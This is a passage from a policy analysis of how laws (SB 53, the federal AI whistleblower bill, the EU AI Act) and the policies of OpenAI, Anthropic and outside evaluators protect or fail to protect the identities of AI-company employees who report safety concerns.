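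Evaluators could measure part of the effect by counting how many employees approach them each quarter without being asked, and publishing the figure. A sharp fall after the dismissals would support Korbak's claim, though it could also mean that employees had found new official channels. For a small company, evaluators would have to publish only a broad range, so that managers could not connect an approach to a particular person.

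### Lawsuits and inquiries

Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said it looked as though OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers". Bot Mutiny pointed out on 3 October that nobody had reported what the information was, and whether Casar's description fits depends partly on that. As of late November 2026, none of the three appears to have sued OpenAI, and no court or regulator appears to have made a finding about the dismissals.

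California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The introduction to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development above safety, but it does not mention the three researchers. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. No court has tested these claims. If they are true, the attorney general will depend heavily on current and former employees to find out what happened inside the company.

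## What AI laws and company policies promise about identity

In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published the "Right to Warn" letter. They asked for a "verifiably anonymous process" for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*. OpenAI pointed out that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

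A hotline meets only part of that request, because reports go only to the company and users must take the company's word that nobody can trace them. Since then, California has passed a law that covers AI whistleblowers, the EU has opened a reporting tool, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies and let in outside evaluators. Most of these measures deal at length with retaliation but only briefly, if at all, with identity.

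### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53*, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to let certain employees report concerns anonymously within the company. These employees can use this process if they believe in good faith that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

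California's SB 53 protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger even if it is lawful, but few may qualify. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the act protects any employee who reports a breach of it. For warnings about a lawful danger, it protects only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The institute finds that definition ambiguous. The law also applies only to employment contracts under Californian law, and contractors were removed from the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

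Limiting the channel to covered employees would also make its users easier to find. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, of whom 80 are covered. If only those 80 could use the channel, each would have a 1 in 80 chance, or 1.25 percent, of having sent a given anonymous warning, before managers considered its contents. If everybody could use it, and a covered employee was ten times as likely as anyone else to do so, the chance for each covered employee would fall to 10 / (80 × 10 + 1,920), or about 0.4 percent. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) commends OpenAI for not restricting its channel to covered employees, though for reasons of access rather than anonymity.

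Companies must also tell covered employees about their rights. They can display a notice in the workplace at all times or, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, send every covered employee a written notice each year and make sure that all of them acknowledge it. Neither method singles anybody out, but the acknowledgements would give a company a list of the people most likely to have sent an anonymous warning.

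Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* describes what a company must do after an insider reports a concern. It must update the insider every month, which requires a two-way channel. At least once a quarter, it must also share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the insider accused of wrongdoing. This keeps the board informed, but more people then read details that could identify the insider. A director who is close to the accused executive can still read them. A summary without identifying details would usually give the board enough information.

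None of these duties expressly forbids a company from trying to identify the person who sent a report. That person could argue that a channel isn't anonymous if the company traces the people who use it, and a court might agree. The argument would not help someone who went to a journalist, because the act stops companies from preventing reports to internal or external authorities, and a newspaper is not an authority of either kind.

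### The federal bill and its proposed amendments

Senator Charles Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in the U.S. Senate in 2025. In December 2025, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* judged new federal protections unlikely in the short term because the Trump administration was concentrating on stopping states from regulating AI. The act was still a bill in July 2026, when Gitau and colleagues urged Congress to pass it.

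The bill would protect current staff, former employees and contractors when they report a breach of federal law involving AI, a security weakness that could let someone steal an advanced system, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger". They could report to a regulator, the Attorney General, Congress, a supervisor or someone else at the company with authority to act, but the bill does not list journalists or outside evaluators.

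The bill does not require any of these recipients to keep the insider's name secret. If she complains to the Labor Department about retaliation, the department must notify everyone named in the complaint, including her employer. The employer needs that notice to respond, but an insider whom managers only suspect would have to confirm their suspicion to get a remedy.

The bill might still punish an employer after it exposes an insider. It forbids an employer to harass an insider or discriminate against her "in any other manner" in the terms of her employment, which is almost the wording the Fifth Circuit applied to Halliburton's email. A court could read the bill the same way. However, many AI companies are in California, where the Fifth Circuit's rulings are not binding.

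In July 2026, AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank, proposed amendments to the bill. These include the presumption of retaliation, the injunctions and the fines. Gitau and colleagues would also drop the words "failure to appropriately respond", because an employer could defeat a claim by pointing to almost any response. They would also cover breaches of state AI law, protect the staff of evaluation organisations, and make deliberate retaliation a crime.

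None of the amendments deals with keeping the insider's identity confidential. One row of their summary is headed "Confidentiality", but it refers to non-disclosure agreements, which protect the employer's secrets. Their comparison of the bill with best practice has no entry for identity either.

Two of the proposals are indirectly relevant to identity. One would forbid employers to "impede, interfere with, restrict, or discourage" protected reports. An insider could argue, even before the company found anyone, that searching for whoever contacted a regulator discourages reports. The draft's only example is contracts, so a court might read it more narrowly. The other proposal would protect disclosure to the public on much the same conditions as Article 15 of the EU directive, such as an imminent danger or the failure of earlier reports. An insider who met one of these conditions would have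 some protection if her employer identified her, but the employer could still try to identify her.

Other proposals would reduce the harm to insiders who are exposed. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, with 44 to 57 percent of it in shares or similar instruments. Courts have not settled whether an employee who loses her job through retaliation can recover shares she had yet to receive. Many AI workers are also on visas that depend on their employer. The amendments would count shares towards double back pay and let a dismissed visa holder stay and work while her case continued. These are good proposals, but they would help an insider only after her employer had at least begun to suspect her. The same bill could include a duty of confidentiality like Australia's.

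Gitau and colleagues mention New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's AI legislation only as rules that a company might break. New duties like these give an insider more to report, but don't in themselves keep the insider's identity secret.

### The EU's AI Act and its reporting tool

The EU whistleblower directive covers violations of the AI Act, according to AIWI. Its confidentiality rule, which also covers indirect clues to a person's identity, therefore binds organisations and national authorities that handle such reports. This also narrows the gap in protection for insiders who report dangers that are otherwise lawful. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, so skipping a safety test could break European law even where no American law required the test.

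In late 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, launched a secure tool for reporting concerns. Karl Koch of AIWI and Abra Ganz of CARMA, two of the four people behind the American amendments, advised the Office while it prepared the tool. Their organisations know the system well but are not impartial about it.

The directive is addressed to member states, so it does not perfectly fit the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. Under Article 6(4), someone who reports to an EU body qualifies for the directive's protection on the same terms as someone who reports to a national authority. But how securely the Office keeps her name depends less on the directive than on the EU's rules for its own staff and how the tool works. A researcher in San Francisco could also report to the Office, but it is doubtful that European law would protect her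 against a Californian employer, so she would be wise to leave her name out.

### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI was the first leading AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024. In January 2026, it replaced that three-page policy with a thirteen-page one. The new policy defines an "AI Safety Concern" as any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society (OpenAI, 2026). The danger need not be illegal or catastrophic, so the policy covers more subjects than either SB 53 or the federal bill.

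Staff can use OpenAI's Integrity Line to report concerns and exchange messages with its Compliance team anonymously. OpenAI promises to respect requests for anonymity and says it cannot access the metadata that would reveal who sent an anonymous report. If someone gives their name, only a limited number of people with a need to know will learn it.

These promises do more to limit who sees her name than who sees her words. Compliance reviews safety concerns with "relevant subject matter experts". For the lowered pass mark, the obvious experts are the five people who knew about the change, and their manager. Any of them might recognise her argument even without metadata. Compliance could instead consult an expert from another team, or ask several teams how they set and change their pass marks.

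The promise is much stronger for staff in Europe. In an appendix for EU countries, OpenAI agrees not to reveal who made a report to anyone beyond authorised staff without that person's explicit consent, unless the law requires it. This also covers information that could indirectly identify them, and OpenAI will warn them before disclosing their identity where the law allows. AIWI noticed that the consent rule appears only in this appendix, so an employee in San Francisco who sent the same report as a colleague in Dublin would not have this promise. OpenAI explains that the appendix adds what local law requires. But it already has to follow the stricter procedure for some staff, so extending it to the rest should take little extra work.

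OpenAI also uses its reporting system to find leakers. The policy's examples of misconduct include "media leaks", the use of unapproved communication channels and taking documents out of the company's systems. Staff can report such misconduct to a manager, to Global Security Investigations or through the Integrity Line. An employee who suspects a colleague of talking to a journalist can therefore report that colleague anonymously, through the same system that protects people who raise safety concerns, and the Security team may lead the investigation.

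A company needs a way to hear about real thefts, but OpenAI's policy sets no condition for starting to look for a source. Barclays, by contrast, required a finding that the allegations were false and malicious before it would identify an anonymous whistleblower. OpenAI defines retaliation to include adverse action intended to discourage others from raising concerns, so a search meant to intimidate staff could break the policy, but one that only had that effect probably would not.

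Under OpenAI's policy, staff can report to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling the company first. The main text does not give them the same freedom to go to journalists, though the European appendix states that the law may protect disclosure to the media in limited circumstances.

An insider may also be unable to enforce these promises. AIWI points out that American companies typically reserve the right to dismiss staff at will, and that OpenAI's policy contains no binding language giving employees rights beyond those in statute. The policy also omits some of what SB 53 requires, such as monthly updates and a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may meet these requirements in practice, but an employee deciding whether to report cannot tell.

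### Anthropic and the unpublished policies

Anthropic's published policy is narrower. According to AIWI, it covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own safety rules, and leaves other misconduct to policies Anthropic had not published. Anonymous reports go through NAVEX software to the Responsible Scaling Officer. When AIWI reviewed the policy, that officer was Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. Reports about the officer go to Anthropic's president. An insider who objects to a decision by the company's leaders is therefore writing to one of them, so it is more important that her report does not identify her.

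The channel also appears to be open to research partners and evaluation organisations, so more people could have sent any given report. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* mentions confidentiality protections in general terms. Anthropic gave more detail in a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) records that Anthropic's answers covered technical protections for confidentiality and protection for staff who report outside the company.

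Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by January 2026, according to AIWI. Outsiders therefore cannot compare who reads reports at these companies, whether managers may look for an anonymous reporter, or what staff may tell regulators and journalists. xAI confirmed to AIWI that it had a non-public policy. Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta did not respond when Transformer asked whether they would publish theirs. An unpublished policy could be better than OpenAI's, though AIWI considers this unlikely.

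Publishing a whistleblowing policy also helps protect identity directly. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) asked companies whether people could read their policies without logging in. If the only copy is on an internal website, the company can check who opened it in the week before a report arrived. A former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically learn if an employee took training on the whistleblowing process. Another insider said it felt uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. OpenAI's policy is public, so an employee can read it at home without leaving a trace at work.

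### What staff may tell outside evaluators

Outside evaluators such as METR could become the independent expert organisation that the "Right to Warn" letter called for. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company encourages staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. This excludes customer data, legally privileged communications and model architecture. A researcher could apparently tell METR about a skipped test without asking anyone's permission.

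It is less clear whether she could do so without her employer finding out. The day before, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story republished by NDTV. The reported terms of the Anthropic agreement do not promise that such conversations will stay private. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that the six researchers use laptops issued by Anthropic, so a written warning to one of them might remain in records that Anthropic controls. A conversation in the office leaves no such record, but colleagues may see who is talking.

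METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the most restricted of which keeps information from most METR staff. METR's team at Anthropic cannot share its work even with colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects. These rules limit how many people could leak an insider's name. However, METR designed them largely to protect what developers and other partners tell it, whereas an employee with a warning about her employer needs METR to keep her name secret from the developer.

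Publication could also expose an employee who spoke to METR. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute those redactions. Anthropic presumably has to see a draft before publication to request redactions, so METR should first remove any clue to which employee told it something.

OpenAI gives its evaluators less freedom. It signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its promise of discussions with "the researchers and engineers responsible for the work". But OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can speak to, and Transluce can speak only to researchers OpenAI has already approved, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR's scope is narrower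 than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged in September.

A list of approved staff affects both what evaluators hear and whom the company suspects. Suppose 40 people work on a system, 4 of them have a serious concern, and an evaluator interviews 8. If the evaluator draws names at random, there is about a 61 percent chance of interviewing at least one of the 4. If the company chooses the names and leaves out known critics, the chance could be zero. Random selection would also protect those who speak, because being interviewed would no longer suggest that a person had asked to be. If the evaluator later reported a problem, the company would have eight possible sources, unless a detail pointed to one. Interviewing all 40 would be better still,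 if the evaluator had time.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that its team of six may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its four months at OpenAI. Readers of the team's report should therefore be able to learn whether OpenAI restricted interviews, which makes the findings easier to judge. This openness does not protect the identity of an employee who speaks up in a meeting OpenAI arranged.

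The federal bill would leave these conversations largely unprotected. It lets staff report to someone "working for the employer" with the authority to investigate. An embedded evaluator with a desk and a company laptop might seem to fit that description, but a court could easily disagree, because METR's value as an evaluator depends on its not working for Anthropic. METR's own staff would also lack protection, since the bill covers only employees and contractors of the company concerned. The amendment on evaluation organisations would correct this second problem but not the first.

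### Where the known anonymous disclosures went

AIWI lists sixteen anonymous AI safety cases from March 2025 to February 2026. Seven concern OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta, one Anthropic and none Google DeepMind. News organisations carried all sixteen stories, but American AI whistleblower rules mostly protect reports to managers and authorities, so they may do little for the people who currently speak out.

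In April 2025, in a case that closely resembles the invented one, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that the company had cut safety evaluations from months to days. According to AIWI, METR corroborated the account. The danger the eight described may not have involved any violation of the law, and neither SB 53 nor the federal bill covers disclosures to a newspaper.

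The list cannot show that insiders prefer journalists to regulators. The sixteen cases come from thirty that AIWI calls "selected" without explaining how it chose them. AIWI documents each case with press reports, so a report to the California attorney general that stayed confidential could not have appeared. At least three of the sixteen cases also rely on government officials or employees, including sources at the Pentagon, who have different legal protection from AI company staff. The number of cases for each company partly reflects how closely reporters watched it.

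### Which routes to exposure remain open

The table shows how far each measure blocks three ways of exposing an insider, assuming that it covers her report.

| Measure | A recipient reveals her name or clues to it | Her employer searches for her | A spokesman names her or confirms a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Partly blocked, because she can leave out her name | Open, unless a court finds that a search defeats the anonymous channel | Open, unless a court treats exposure as retaliation |
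| S. 1792 as introduced | Open | Open | Open, unless a court treats exposure as retaliation |
| S. 1792 with the July 2026 amendments | Open | Possibly blocked, if the search discourages reports | Possibly blocked, for the same reason |
| EU AI Act with the whistleblower directive | Blocked for those who handle her report | No express ban | Blocked if the name came from her report |
| OpenAI's policy outside the EU | Partly blocked by the need-to-know rule | Partly blocked for anonymous users of the Integrity Line | Partly blocked if the name came from her report |
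| OpenAI's policy in the EU | Blocked, including indirect clues | Partly blocked for anonymous users of the Integrity Line | Blocked if the name came from her report |
| Anthropic's policy | Partly blocked, because she can leave out her name | Unclear | Unclear |
| Agreements with evaluators | Unclear | Open | Open |

The European rules protect best against careless or disloyal recipients of a report. No measure in the table clearly stops an employer from searching for a source. Japan's new law will prohibit this from December 2026, but only for the reports it covers. The measures in the table give almost no protection to an insider who goes straight to a journalist, unless the insider meets the directive's conditions for public disclosure.

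### Why companies want limits

AI companies mainly defend limits on disclosure by citing trade secrets. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose such secrets, according to The Information. Anthropic later supported SB 53. Transformer considers it reasonable for executives to fear that staff might release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. A model's design can be worth billions of dollars to a competitor, and a company cannot make it secret again once a newspaper has printed it.

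Evaluators present a similar risk because they may work for several developers. Anthropic gives this reason for withholding model architecture from METR, though it says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when they really matter. Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. But the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of a danger, as a person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters. One example is a new design that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

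In the post introducing its policy, OpenAI (2026) also cites the importance of its technology to American security as one reason its confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former staff to reveal trade secrets. Those agreements are subject to the staff's right to make protected disclosures. The security concern is serious if the secret is a set of model weights that a hostile government could use.

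These reasons support restrictions on what an insider may disclose and to whom, but they are much weaker reasons for letting managers learn who she is. A regulator can keep her name from her employer without revealing how a model works, and an evaluator can protect both a company's designs and an employee's identity. Companies legitimately worry that a ban on searching would protect a thief, but they could still investigate a specific loss of files with independent approval.

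Security can also be a reason to protect insiders. The federal bill would protect an employee who warns that someone could steal an advanced AI system, and she may be the only person willing to report it. A company can forbid employees to send a model's weights to a newspaper and still promise not to try to identify anyone who tells the attorney general that the weights are poorly secured.
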